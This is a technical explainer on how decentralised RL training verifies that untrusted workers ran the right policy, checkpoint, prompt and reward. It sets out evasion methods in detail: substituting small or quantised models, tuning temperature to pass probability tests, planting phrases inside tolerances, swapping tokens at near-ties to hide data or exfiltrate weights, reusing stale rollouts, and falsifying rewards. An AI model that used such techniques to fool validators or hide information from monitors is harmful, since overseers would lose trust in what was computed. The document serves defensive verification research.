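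In the honest version, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one parallel pass. The software then keeps or replaces each proposal so that the text has exactly the large model's probabilities. Suppose the draft model picks "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20%, while the large model would pick "cat" 60% of the time. The software keeps every "dog" and 75% of the "cats", and replaces the remaining "cats" with "dog", so "cat" appears 80% × 0.75 = 60% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues note that this method often makes generation two to three times as fast.

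The cheating worker also runs both models but skips the replacement, so "cat" stays at 80%. The two workers may use nearly the same software, and only their tokens differ.

### The probabilities of the chosen tokens

INTELLECT-2's validators ran the policy on every answer they checked, which also gave them the probability it assigned to each of the worker's tokens. Jaghouar and colleagues expected these probabilities to cluster near 1 for an honest worker, because a model usually gives most of the probability to one token and samples it. The validators looked for a second cluster near 0, which appears when a small model writes the text because the policy gives some of that model's tokens almost no probability.

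Templar Research, by contrast, says that large models often produce two clusters themselves, one of them near zero, while small models produce a single cluster near zero. The measurements by Karvonen and colleagues fit INTELLECT-2's account better. In honest runs, only 1% of the chosen tokens had a probability below 0.06 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and below 0.015 for Llama-3.1-8B. However, the sampler in these runs left out the least likely tokens, which removes some of the low probabilities that grail's validators may have seen.

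Text from a small model contains more tokens that are improbable under the required model. Templar Research tried several statistics for detecting this and found most too noisy or too sensitive to the prompt. The two that worked were the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and, in harder cases, the median. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, the 10th percentile is the probability of the 100th least likely token. If 4% of an honest worker's tokens have a probability below 0.05, and using a small model raises that share to 12%, the 10th percentile falls below 0.05, while the median may barely move.

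A worker can get past such a test by changing the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights and lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.89. A detector based on the average log-probability of the tokens then did little better than guessing. Their figures imply that the 10th percentile fails too. It was about 0.17 in honest runs and 0.14 with 4-bit weights, but lowering the temperature as well raised it to 0.20, a better score than the honest runs got.

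### The manipulations on grail

Grail's validators compute their statistics over the whole answer and again over its opening because workers tried two manipulations early in the deployment. One was the prefill–decode split, which lowers the probabilities throughout the answer.

The other was the edited opening, in which workers put a shortcut or the solution into the first few tokens to get a much shorter answer. Because grail pays by the number of valid rollouts, shorter answers earn more per hour of computing. Such an answer has only a handful of improbable tokens, too few to shift a percentile taken over the whole text, but they stand out in the opening.

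Templar Research treats a failed probability test as a soft failure, unlike a failed hidden-state proof, because an unusual prompt or chance in sampling can give an honest worker's rollout a low 10th percentile. Validators act on these failures only when a significant fraction of a worker's sampled rollouts fail within one six-minute window.

Suppose 2% of honest rollouts fail the test, the validator checks 32 rollouts per worker in each window, and the limit is eight failures. An honest worker would reach that limit about once in six million windows. But a worker that falsifies one rollout in ten would fail about four of the 32 checks and usually stay under the limit. Falsifying so few rollouts saves a lazy worker little computation, but it may be enough for a saboteur.

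Templar Research acknowledges that it has not formally ruled out every attack of this type.

### Where an answer may stop

A model ends its answer by producing an end-of-text token. INTELLECT-2's validators accepted an answer only if it reached the maximum length or ended with this token at a point where the policy gave it a probability above 0.1. Without this minimum, a worker could generate a few hundred tokens, add the end-of-text token and collect full pay.

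The floor on the end-of-text probability rejects some honest rollouts. If the policy gives the end-of-text token a 5% chance at each of ten points in an answer, an honest worker will stop at one of them 40% of the time, and the validator will reject the rollout. This should be rare for a policy that has learned to stop only after its final answer, because the probability is then close to 1 at the end and close to 0 everywhere else.

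The floor also lets some dishonest work through. A worker can stop at a point where the policy would continue almost nine times out of ten. It can also write "The answer is 7" after the first paragraph, which makes the end-of-text token quite likely. The validator then has to notice that this sentence, which is only a few tokens long, was improbable.

### Fixing the random draws

All of these tests must allow for chance, because an honest worker can draw any token that has a reasonable probability. Token-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues published with their activation fingerprint, removes most of this randomness. The organisers assign each rollout a sampling seed, from which the worker and the validator derive the same random numbers. The worker must not choose the seed, because it could then try seeds until one produced the answer it wanted.

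vLLM, which INTELLECT-2's workers ran, samples with a method called the Gumbel-Max trick. For every possible token *i*, it draws a random number g_i from the Gumbel distribution and computes

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

where ℓ_i is the token's logit and T is the temperature. It then picks the token with the largest z. Over many draws, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires.

The validator runs prefill over the worker's text to get its own logits, adds the same random numbers, and finds the winner at every position. The score at each position is the winner's z minus the z of the worker's token, so it is zero when the two tokens match. Karvonen and colleagues cap very high scores, then average over many tokens.

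Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "so" with a logit of 2 and "thus" with a logit of 1, and the temperature is 1. Their probabilities are 73% and 27%. The table shows three possible draws.

| Random number for "so" | Random number for "thus" | z for "so" | z for "thus" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.50 | 2.30 | 0.50 | "so", by 1.80 |
| 0.30 | 1.28 | 2.30 | 2.28 | "so", by 0.02 |
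| 0.30 | 1.90 | 2.30 | 2.90 | "thus", by 0.60 |

In the second row, an honest worker on another GPU might compute logits of 1.98 and 1.01, which give z values of 2.28 and 2.29. It would then send "thus" and score 0.02, which is ordinary rounding noise. A worker that sends "thus" in the first row scores 1.80, which is too large to be explained by rounding. A test based on probabilities would treat the two cases alike because "thus" has a probability of 27% in both.

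A fixed seed makes the 0.1 floor unnecessary, because the end-of-text token must be selected by the seeded draw like any other token. It also settles the confusion over speculative decoding. A worker can draft tokens with a small model using the same random numbers, run the policy over the draft, keep the tokens before the first mismatch, replace the mismatched token with the policy's choice, and continue. Apart from rounding, the result is the text the policy would have written alone, so a worker that corrects every mismatch has done the job honestly.

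Standard speculative decoding uses random numbers differently, so a worker running it would fail the check. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a version of the check for that case, in which the worker records how it arrived at each token, but did not test it.

### What Token-DiFR detects

An agreement rate of 98% is weaker evidence than it appears, because at most positions one token is so probable that it is chosen whatever the random numbers are. Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched, depending on the model. With the right seed but 4-bit weights, 92% or 93% matched.

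Some honest setups also fell short of 98%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest worker on an A100 matched an H200 validator on 97% of tokens, and one using Hugging Face's software matched on 95%. A worker that cheated by storing its KV cache in 8 bits matched on 96%. Karvonen and colleagues judged the Hugging Face runs too far off to count as ordinary noise and left them out of their main baseline. The organisers of an open pool would have to either prescribe the software or accept workers that use 8-bit caches.

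The table shows detection scores for that model, with honest runs from both types of GPU. The scores use the same scale and 1% limit on false alarms as the earlier tables.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
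| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper reports that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights with a score above 0.999 within 300 tokens, but that result doesn't include the limit on false alarms. With the limit, 1,000 tokens are enough. The activation fingerprint needed only four tokens, because a wrong model's hidden states differ even where its tokens agree. But a 6,000-token rollout is more than long enough for Token-DiFR, which needs no extra data from the worker.

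The change in temperature went undetected even after 10,000 tokens. Multiplying the random numbers by 1.1 instead of 1.0 changes the chosen token at only about 1% of positions, and honest runs on different GPUs already disagree at 2% or 3%. When the worker and validator had the same GPU type, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. It also showed up in the average log-probability, although a worker can manipulate that average. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend computing several scores, which takes almost no extra work once the validator has the logits.

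A high score doesn't prove fraud. Karvonen and colleagues also tested five commercial providers of Llama-3.1-8B at temperature zero, where no seed is needed. Two of the providers with high scores were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. In a training run, an honest owner with an outdated configuration file could get similarly high scores.

### LOGIC, the rank test and VeriLLM

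In LOGIC, the worker reports the 20 most probable candidates for each token with their log-probabilities, which takes 25 to 31 bytes per token after compression. The validator recomputes these lists at a few random positions, ten by default, and compares them with the worker's using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest gap between two distributions and gives a value near 1 when they are alike. In Singh's tests with a 3-billion-weight model, the pass mark was 0.95. Honest workers scored above 0.999, a worker running a 1-billion-weight model scored about 0.006, and one with 8-bit weights scored about 0.15.

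Singh argues that LOGIC stops a worker from writing with a small model, because the worker would report the small model's probabilities. But the worker can run the required model over the finished text and report its probabilities. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts LOGIC in the same class as TOPLOC for this reason. LOGIC's advantage is that it works with unmodified inference software.

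Zhu and colleagues published the rank-based uniformity test in 2025 for customers who can't see inside a commercial service. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the tester generates about 100 answers to a prompt with a trusted copy of the model and finds where the service's answer ranks among them in probability. Over many prompts, an honest service's ranks are spread evenly from top to bottom. The test needs no seed, and it examines the tokens themselves, so a cheating worker gains nothing by running a prefill pass afterwards. However, the test couldn't reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals, and generating 100 answers to check one takes far too much computation for routine use on rollouts. A worker can also send any answer it likes, as long as its ranks look even over many prompts.

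*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network where several workers each run some of a model's layers and other workers check them. The checkers recompute the last hidden state, work out the next token, and compare it with the one in the answer. Their rule takes the most probable token, so it suits greedy decoding, but honest rollouts sampled at temperature 1 would often fail it. If the checkers replayed seeded draws instead, the check would be much like Token-DiFR.

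VeriLLM has another defence against the small-model trick. A central scheduler sends each new token back to the first worker before the next step begins, and the workers sign their hidden states at every step, so no worker can write the whole answer first and process it in one pass afterwards. In tests with a 7-billion-weight model, Wang and colleagues detected more than 99.8% of forged outputs. This protection depends on splitting the model among workers, but most rollout workers run the whole policy on their own machine.

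### How far a saboteur can go inside the tolerance

If a validator uses only a percentile test, a saboteur can plant a phrase almost anywhere except the opening. Twenty tokens are 0.3% of a 6,000-token answer, so they don't move the 10th percentile, however improbable they are. The top-50 filter from the poisoning experiments would stop many such phrases, but it let the false arithmetic through.

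Token-DiFR reveals a planted word if the validator checks individual token scores as well as the average. If the policy gives the planted word a probability of 0.001 and another word a probability near 1, the planted word typically scores around 7. Averaged over 6,000 tokens, that score contributes about 0.001, far below the average of 0.05 for a worker using 4-bit weights. Similarly, Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. The average did not detect it on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a score that counted only the most extreme 0.01% of values detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

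A saboteur can also exploit a cut-off in the sampler. The workers in these tests ignored the least likely tokens, but rounding sometimes made the worker and validator disagree about which tokens to ignore. In honest runs, the validator would have excluded about 0.04% to 0.12% of the worker's tokens, or roughly two to seven in a 6,000-token answer. If the validator accepts any answer with only a few excluded tokens, a saboteur could insert a few of any kind. The validator should instead check how far outside the cut-off these tokens fall, or the organisers can have the workers sample without a cut-off.

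A worker can still cheat on near-ties. It has to know the seed to do its job, so it can compute the gap between the winning token and the runner-up and substitute the runner-up only where the gap is tiny. Rinberg and colleagues studied how a hacked server could use this to smuggle out a model's weights in the wording of its answers. Their fixed-seed check reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%, making the theft more than 200 times slower. A rollout worker usually has the weights already, but it could use the same substitutions to influence the text.

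Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how well the noise in honest runs hides such substitutions. Across four models, honest runs differed from the validator's choice on 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, and 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch, so a validator can't reject an answer for a single mismatch. But mismatches were common only at near-ties. They occurred at 10% to 40% of the closest near-ties and at fewer than 0.1% of the positions with the widest gaps between candidate tokens.

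Their detector records whether each answer contains a mismatch at a gap above certain sizes, and accumulates evidence when such answers are more frequent than in honest runs. The chance of it ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, if the prompts, model and software match those used for calibration. Reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step, so the organisers would need to check regularly that the calibration still holds.

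Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the seed and substituted tokens only where the gap was at most 0.1. The detector caught this attacker in every trial on Qwen3-32B, after a median of 30 answers, and in every trial on a 3-billion-weight Llama model. Within 250 answers, it caught the attacker in no trials on Qwen3-30B-A3B and in 1.7% of trials on another mixture-of-experts model (a design that uses only part of its weights for each token). Honest runs of those two models were noisier, which made the substitutions harder to detect. INTELLECT-2's policy was the same size as Qwen3-32B and was not a mixture of experts, so the attack may be easier to detect on it.

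Under the Gumbel-Max rule, an undetected saboteur who sends a favourite word whenever its z is within 0.1 of the winner's would multiply the odds of that word by e^0.1, or about 1.105. A word the policy would choose 50% of the time would then appear 52.5% of the time, and a word with a probability of 0.1% would rise to 0.11%. For the 50% word, the leftover push on the policy would be 0.025 times the advantage, compared with 0.2 times in the earlier example, where the worker's model used a word 70% of the time instead of 50%.

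A single substitution early in an answer can also change everything after it. A worker could use a few near-ties to generate several acceptable answers and submit the one it prefers, though it would need computing time for each one.

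## How is a rollout tied to the right version of the policy?

Organisers tie a rollout to the right version of the policy mostly through timing and bookkeeping. They can stop a worker from submitting answers it prepared before a checkpoint came out, and they can link each rollout to one checkpoint, one prompt and one worker. They can't yet be sure that the worker ran the newest weights rather than those from the step before. Checkpoints one step apart are so similar that a fingerprint check loose enough to allow for different GPUs may accept both, and nobody appears to have published a test of this. A worker only a few steps behind probably does little harm.

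### Why several versions are in use at once

INTELLECT-2's workers were at least two steps behind the trainer. They fell one step behind because they generated rollouts while the trainer updated the weights, and another because downloading a checkpoint took 14 minutes of a 22-minute training step. Workers with fast connections started using each checkpoint sooner, so the pool was often using more than one version at once.

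Those 14 minutes imply a transfer rate of about 590 megabits per second. An owner with a 100-megabit home connection would need 83 minutes per checkpoint, and the trainer would finish three more steps in that time. That owner can't keep up and has a strong reason to keep using old weights without saying so.

Jaghouar and colleagues let workers fall four steps behind in a trial without harm, but this is only indirect evidence that the main run, INTELLECT-2, would have tolerated the same delay. INTELLECT-2's policy had about 20 times as many weights as the trial's and wrote answers much longer than the trial's limit of 2,048 tokens. For the main run, they aimed for a delay of two steps.

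One rollout can also contain text from several versions of the policy. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes asynchronous GRPO on a single cluster, where an answer may span two consecutive versions and the inference software recomputes its KV cache after each change of weights. A validator would depend on this recomputation, because without it the later hidden states would mix two sets of weights, and a prefill pass with either set would fail to reproduce them.

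*RollVerify* (2026) describes a system that carries unfinished answers over into later training steps. Before a worker resumes one, the system cuts off any ending that has drifted too far from the updated policy. Each stretch of tokens in such a run needs its own version label, and the validator has to check it against the right checkpoint.

### INTELLECT-2's bookkeeping

INTELLECT-2's workers checked a central step counter to see what to work on, so a machine could join or leave at any time without anyone reassigning its work. Once a step had enough rollouts, the counter advanced to the next step.

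The relay servers kept only the five latest checkpoints, which cover less than two hours of training at 22 minutes per step. This saved disk space, and Jaghouar and colleagues also considered the limit useful because the run typically rejected or discarded rollouts from outdated versions.

A worker compared the SHA-256 checksum of its assembled file with the one the trainer had published. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and nobody knows how to construct two files that produce the same 32 bytes. If the checksums differed, the worker skipped that version and waited for the next one, because a second download would probably have finished too late to be useful.

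The checksum gave the validator no evidence of which policy version produced the rollout, because the worker computed it on its own machine, and a correct file on the disk doesn't prove that the GPU loaded it.

### Grail's six-minute windows

According to Templar Research, Grail divided time into windows of 30 blocks on its blockchain, or about six minutes, and the trainer published a new checkpoint at the end of each window.

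| Window | Workers | Validators | Trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Write rollouts with the checkpoint from the end of window 9 | Check the rollouts from window 9 | Trains on the rollouts from window 9 |
| 11 | Write rollouts with the checkpoint from the end of window 10 | Check the rollouts from window 10 | Trains on the rollouts from window 10 |

INTELLECT-2's trainer waited for the validators' results, but grail's trained on a batch while the validators were still checking it. To limit the risk, grail took rollouts only from workers with a good record. A worker that started submitting bad rollouts could still influence one window before the validators banned it. Templar Research reports that this did not destabilise training.

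The first published run made about 320 updates in 100 windows, or about three per window. The attacks in Gensyn's experiments took 20 or more iterations to have a strong effect, so a saboteur has little time in one window. But someone with many accounts in good standing could use them one after another.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a later version of grail, in which the trainer never stopped to wait for data and instead drew batches from a buffer of rollouts from several windows, each labelled with its age. The buffer favoured fresh rollouts and deleted old ones, and the trainer made up to eight updates per window. According to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*, Covenant AI, which ran grail, left the Bittensor blockchain network on 10 April 2026, so these schedules describe grail before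 that date.

A validator in either system can judge which policy version produced a rollout from the version the worker reports, the rollout's arrival time, and the numbers the worker computed.

### What a signed statement adds

A worker can easily lie about which version of the policy it used. A digital signature stops the worker from denying or changing its claim later, but doesn't prove that the claim is true.

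A useful record would contain the checkpoint's hash, the training step, the prompt, the worker's address, and a hash of the tokens and fingerprint, all signed by the worker. INTELLECT-2 had several of these parts. Each contributor had a cryptographic address for signing, workers uploaded files through signed links, and a public ledger recorded each new file. Miahi and Belilovsky describe how the trainer on grail also signed a list of the SHA-256 hashes of all files in a checkpoint, which prevents a storage company from swapping the weights unnoticed.

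With such records, validators can spot a rollout that someone submits twice. If the prompt and the random draws depend on the worker's address, validators can also catch a worker who signs another worker's tokens, because those tokens answer the wrong prompt.

The trainer's signature also protects the workers. If the organisers accuse a worker's owner of using outdated weights, the owner can show which checkpoint hash the trainer had published for that step. The remaining question is whether the GPU actually ran those weights, which a signature cannot establish.

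### Old answers and seeds nobody can know in advance

A deadline stops late rollouts, but it doesn't stop a worker from preparing rollouts too early. INTELLECT-2 computed each prompt seed as the worker's address times the step number, plus the worker's number of submissions for that step. The worker's owner knows all of these in advance, so at step 50 a worker could compute its prompts for step 60, answer them with the weights it already had, and submit the answers ten steps later.

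The seed should therefore include a value that nobody knows before the checkpoint is released. The checkpoint's own hash would work, because changing a single weight changes it. Public randomness is another option. The code repository for one-covenant's *grail* describes drawing problems using the hash of a block from the current window and randomness from drand, a public service that publishes random numbers at regular intervals.

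Workers can also reuse their own old answers when a task comes up again. This would rarely have worked on INTELLECT-2, which had 285,000 tasks and used 256 prompts per step. Even a worker that had written every rollout in the first 100 steps would have had answers to at most 9% of the tasks.

On grail, reuse would have been much easier, because the training set had only 7,000 problems. The top worker delivered more than 7,000 rollouts per window, enough for 16 answers to each of about 440 problems. After 11 windows, or just over an hour, that worker would have had answers to about half of the set, some of them up to 35 updates old.

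A worker can run the current checkpoint over an old answer to get a genuine fingerprint for it, as it can with text from a small model. The token probabilities will look normal because a recent version of the same policy wrote the text. A validator can reject exact copies by storing a hash of every accepted answer, but the worker can evade this check by changing one harmless token.

Giving each step a new sampling seed catches reuse much more reliably. Tokens reused from an earlier step were sampled with the wrong seed, which Token-DiFR detects easily even if the old and new checkpoints are almost identical, because its check depends on the seed as well as the weights.

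But a worker needs only the 32-byte hash to compute the new seed, and it can get the hash without downloading the 62 GB of weights. It can then keep running the previous checkpoint and still answer the right prompt with the right random draws, before the deadline and under the right label.

One way to get evidence that a worker has the new weights is to publish a random number after the checkpoint and require each worker to return the hash of that number followed by all the weights. A worker without the weights couldn't compute the hash itself, though another machine that has them could do it on the worker's behalf. The hash wouldn't prove that the worker's GPU used the new weights to generate the rollout, but a worker that has already downloaded them gains little by running the old ones.

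Smaller downloads would remove most of the temptation to keep using an old policy. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of a policy's stored weights don't change from one update to the next, so grail's trainer sent only the changed values and their positions. For a 7-billion-weight policy, this patch averaged 108 MB, compared with 14 GB for the full file. At 400 megabits per second, a worker needed about 4 seconds to download, apply and check a patch, compared with 281 seconds for a full download. The trainer still published a full checkpoint every 50 versions for new workers and those that had missed too many updates.

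A worker that applies the patch gets the trainer's weights bit for bit, then checks their SHA-256 hash, so the check covers the weights and not just the patch. If INTELLECT-2's checkpoints had been 100 times smaller, the owner with the 100-megabit connection would have needed 50 seconds to download a checkpoint instead of 83 minutes.

### Can a fingerprint tell one checkpoint from the next?

TOPLOC has a known weakness with lightly fine-tuned models, which suggests that it can't tell consecutive checkpoints of a policy apart. When Ong and colleagues tested it on swapped models, at least 125 of the 128 exponents mismatched in every case, compared with at most 28 in honest runs. Consecutive checkpoints should produce mismatch counts much closer to those of honest runs, and no test covered that range.

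The weight measurements show that consecutive checkpoints are close. The trainer keeps each weight as a 32-bit number but runs the policy with weights rounded to 16 bits. A 16-bit weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, one update moves the 32-bit weight by about 0.000003, so the rounded value usually stays the same. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that a weight of 0.01 in the middle of its rounding interval needs about 13 updates in the same direction before its 16-bit value changes.

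They measured this on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, each trained with GRPO for 400 updates.

| Updates between the two versions | 16-bit weights that were identical |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 99% |
| Up to 8 | More than 98% |
| 32 | More than 97% |

The share of changed weights grows slowly, partly because many updates cancel out. INTELLECT-2's learning rate was ten times lower, but each training step contained eight updates. If each update was about as large as the learning rate, as with Adam, the usual optimiser, a weight of 0.01 would have needed roughly 130 updates in the same direction, or 16 training steps, to change. INTELLECT-2's consecutive checkpoints were therefore probably at least as similar as those in the table.

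An update that changes few weights doesn't necessarily have a small effect on the hidden states. As a rough estimate, suppose 1% of the weights in a matrix each move up or down at random to the next 16-bit value, a change of about 0.6%. A typical output of that matrix then changes by 0.6% × √0.01, or 0.06%. TOPLOC's 16-bit check tolerates an average difference of 4% to 8%. But training moves weights to make particular tokens more or less probable, not at random, and the effects add up over dozens of layers, so the actual change in the last hidden state is probably larger. Nobody seems to have measured how much larger.

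Miahi and Belilovsky state that the grail proof prevents workers from submitting rollouts from outdated checkpoints. They report no experiment with neighbouring checkpoints, and neither do Templar Research or Ong and colleagues. The claim can be true only if using the previous checkpoint changes the grail sums more than switching to another GPU does. Otherwise, any tolerance that accepts honest workers will also accept rollouts from the previous checkpoint.

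Anyone who has saved a run's checkpoints could easily test whether the validator rejects rollouts from old versions of the policy. They could generate rollouts with versions that are one, two, eight and 32 steps old, on several types of GPU, and count how many the validator accepts.

Grail's validators also compared the log-probabilities that workers reported with those of the correct checkpoint. This check may be more sensitive to a change of version. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested a way to detect when a commercial service changes its model without telling users. They fine-tuned five models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, for different numbers of steps at a learning rate of 0.000001. They then sent the one-letter prompt "x" ten times each to the original and altered models, and compared the average log-probabilities of the most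 likely first tokens. This detected a single training step on a single conversation, even though both training and inference used 16-bit numbers.

The method averages several readings because a single one is too noisy to reveal such a small change. Averaging reduces the random noise but preserves the effect of the altered weights. Changes from LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that adds small matrices to a frozen model, were much harder to detect. For the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights only about 1/3,000 as far as an ordinary step.

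The noise in that experiment came from other requests in the same batch. In an open pool, a different type of GPU can also shift the numbers in a consistent direction, which averaging doesn't remove. The validator might then mistake an honest worker with unusual hardware for one with old weights.

The validator can keep both the old and new checkpoints, so it could run each over the text and check which fits the worker's numbers better. The worker's GPU should affect both comparisons about equally, so most of its effect would cancel out. With fixed random draws, the validator could also look only at the positions where the two versions choose different tokens and count how often the worker's token matches the old version's. Either test needs a second prefill pass, so the organisers might use it on a few rollouts per worker and add up the evidence over time. Both tests are untested, but they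 are better suited than a fixed threshold to identifying which version the worker used. A cryptographic proof could settle this, but it would require a new weight commitment for every checkpoint.

### How much a slightly old version matters

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement-learning experiments, notes that the importance-sampling update assumes that the policy that generated the rollouts is still the one in training. Strictly, every asynchronous run breaks this assumption, even when its workers are honest. In INTELLECT-2, a worker that skipped one download would have increased its delay from two steps to three, still within the four that the trial covered.

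Templar Research compared grail with a conventional setup that collected fresh rollouts for every update. Grail's rollouts were up to eight steps old, but the learning curves and final test scores of the two setups were nearly the same. This was a single run with a 1.5-billion-weight model, and Templar Research cautions that the result isn't statistically conclusive.

Longer delays can make training unstable. Miahi and Belilovsky also trained models on four trainers that each made several updates before combining them, while the workers kept using the last shared checkpoint. Qwen models were stable with eight updates between refreshes, but a 3-billion-weight Llama model became unstable with more than four. Old rollouts may not have been the only cause, because the trainers' weights also drifted apart during those updates.

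These results suggest that a worker a few steps behind does about as much harm as a slow connection, which the run has to tolerate anyway. A worker that never updates its weights does more harm. During grail's first run, the policy's accuracy on its training problems rose from about 3% to 41%. A worker still using the starting weights at the end would have returned mostly groups with no correct answer, and the trainer would have learned nothing from them. The new policy would probably also have given that worker's tokens low probability, so a validator would have had a better chance of noticing.

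Nobody has shown that rollouts between these cases, perhaps 10 to 50 steps old, are harmless or that a validator would notice them.

A false version label can also defeat the trainer's precautions. Grail's buffer favoured fresh rollouts, so an old rollout labelled as new would have entered training more often than the organisers intended. If the validator can't tell the last five versions apart, a saboteur can answer each prompt with all five and submit the answer it likes best. This gives the saboteur some choice even when the random draws are fixed, although it must do the full computation for each extra answer.

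The organisers could reduce the incentive to lie by accepting rollouts from the last three or four versions at full pay, as long as the worker names the version correctly. Owners with slow connections would then have no reason to mislabel these rollouts, and the trainer could weight each one according to its true age.

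## How are prompts, tool results and rewards checked?

A validator checks a prompt by working out which question the worker should have received, and checks a reward by scoring the answer again. Both checks take very little computing for mathematics problems. Scoring programming tasks takes more, because the validator has to run untrusted code. Tool results are the hardest to check, because if a worker forges a search result and runs the policy on it, the hidden states still match and the tokens are the ones the policy would choose given that result. The organisers can run the tools themselves, have the tool's operator sign each result, or repeat the tool calls afterwards.

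### Which question a worker must answer

INTELLECT-2 picked each worker's questions with the seed rule described earlier, which Jaghouar and colleagues wrote as

seed = address × step + number of submissions for this step

The aim was to stop workers from choosing easy questions or ones they had already answered. Suppose a worker's address is 7. Real addresses have dozens of digits, but the arithmetic is the same.

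| Training step | Files already submitted for this step | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 700 |
| 100 | 1 | 701 |
| 101 | 0 | 707 |

Suppose seed 700 picks a hard geometry problem and seed 701 picks an easy sum. The worker can't skip to the sum, because its first file for step 100 has to contain the question from seed 700. The validator computes the seed, draws the question from it and rejects the file if the questions differ.

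A worker can save computation by choosing easy questions, because their answers are usually shorter. If the policy kept to the target lengths in INTELLECT-2's prompts, a worker that chose only prompts with a 2,000-token target would generate a third as many tokens per answer as an honest worker. The seed therefore has to fix the target length as well as the question.

### Questions a worker can still avoid

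The rule doesn't force a worker to answer. A worker can look at the geometry problem, skip step 100 and return for step 101.

If one question in ten is easy, an owner with 20 addresses has an 88% chance that at least one of them starts the step with an easy question. Creating an address takes a fraction of a second, so the owner can also generate thousands, compute their future questions and register only the best ones. About one address in a thousand would get an easy first question at three given steps.

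Adding a random number that nobody knows before the checkpoint comes out prevents this search, just as it prevents workers from preparing answers in advance. Requiring a deposit for each address makes it expensive to hold many. Grail's pay rule also discourages holding several addresses, because an owner who splits the same work evenly between two gets, in total, an eighth of the score that one address would get. A saboteur who doesn't care about pay can still collect addresses, and may prefer hard questions, where a poisoned answer can receive a larger advantage.

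The organisers can also look for a pattern in what a worker leaves out. With five target lengths drawn evenly, about 20% of an honest worker's prompts should have a 2,000-token target. Over 200 prompts, that share typically varies by about three percentage points by chance, so 40% would stand out. But a slow honest machine may also finish mostly short answers before the step closes, so the pattern alone doesn't prove cheating.

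A prompt check can fail honest workers, as happened in Grail. Grail's worker software drops a whole group of 16 answers if the fingerprint of any one of them fails (Grail, *Miner Setup*). Validators used to work out each group's seed from its place in the file, so one dropped group shifted the seeds and made that worker fail its prompt checks (erfanMhi, 2026, *feat(release): distributed trainer, full SGLang pipeline migration, 5k unique-rollout cap*). Validators now use the group number that the worker publishes.

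That fixes the bug, but the validator can no longer learn anything from a gap in the numbers. A worker could leave out group 3 because its question was hard, unless the validator also limits how many groups may be missing. INTELLECT-2's counter avoids this problem because it advances only when a file arrives.

### Writing several answers and sending one

A worker given the correct prompt can still generate several answers and submit the one it prefers. If the policy uses some phrase in 10% of its answers, a saboteur who generates five can submit one with the phrase 41% of the time, even though the policy generated every token in it. Selecting answers this way also produced the overlong answers in Gensyn's poisoning experiments.

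A worker can also save compute by abandoning answers that run long. Suppose half of all answers take 2,000 tokens and half take 10,000, for an average of 6,000. A worker that gives up whenever an answer passes 2,000 tokens needs two attempts on average, or 4,000 tokens per accepted answer. It does a third less work, and the trainer never receives the long answers.

A fixed sampling seed removes almost all of a worker's choice over which answer to return, because regenerating the answer gives the same text apart from differences caused by rounding. Karvonen and colleagues found that when honest machines disagree on a token, there are typically only two or three candidates.

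The 16 answers in a group need different seeds, or they would all be identical. The organisers could derive each seed from the training step, the question, the answer's place in the group and a public random number. If places are numbered 0 to 15, a worker that sends an answer numbered 16 has left out one of those draws. Because the seed doesn't include the worker's address, an owner who gets the same question at two addresses would get the same answers twice.

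With seeded sampling and INTELLECT-2's submission counter, a worker that discards a group gets the same question and random numbers on its next attempt, so it can only submit that group or submit nothing until the next step. Grail's trainer publishes the temperature, length limit and sampling cut-offs with each checkpoint. Grail's guide doesn't list a sampling seed among these settings, so a worker could apparently keep resampling until it got a favorable answer.

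### Scoring the answer again

INTELLECT-2's validators checked workers' scores only against bounds. Bounds can catch a reported score of 1,000, but not a score of 1 for a wrong answer. Templar Research reports that grail's validator computes the reward itself and compares it with the worker's.

INTELLECT-2's length penalty of 0.0003 points per token loosens the bounds further. An answer could reach about 32,000 tokens, which would lose about 9 points if the target were 2,000, so bounds that accept every honest score must run from about −9 to 1.

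Suppose nine of the 16 answers in a group are correct and the worker reports a reward of −9 for one of the correct ones. That answer gets an advantage of about −3.8, and even the seven wrong answers get advantages slightly above zero. The trainer would push the policy strongly away from a correct solution.

The validator can rule this out without running any scoring code, because it knows the target length and can count the tokens. If the target is 6,000 tokens and the answer has 4,800, the penalty is 0.36, so the total can only be 0.64 for a correct answer or −0.36 for a wrong one. The worker can then lie only about whether the answer is correct. For mathematics, the validator checks this by comparing the final result with the known solution.

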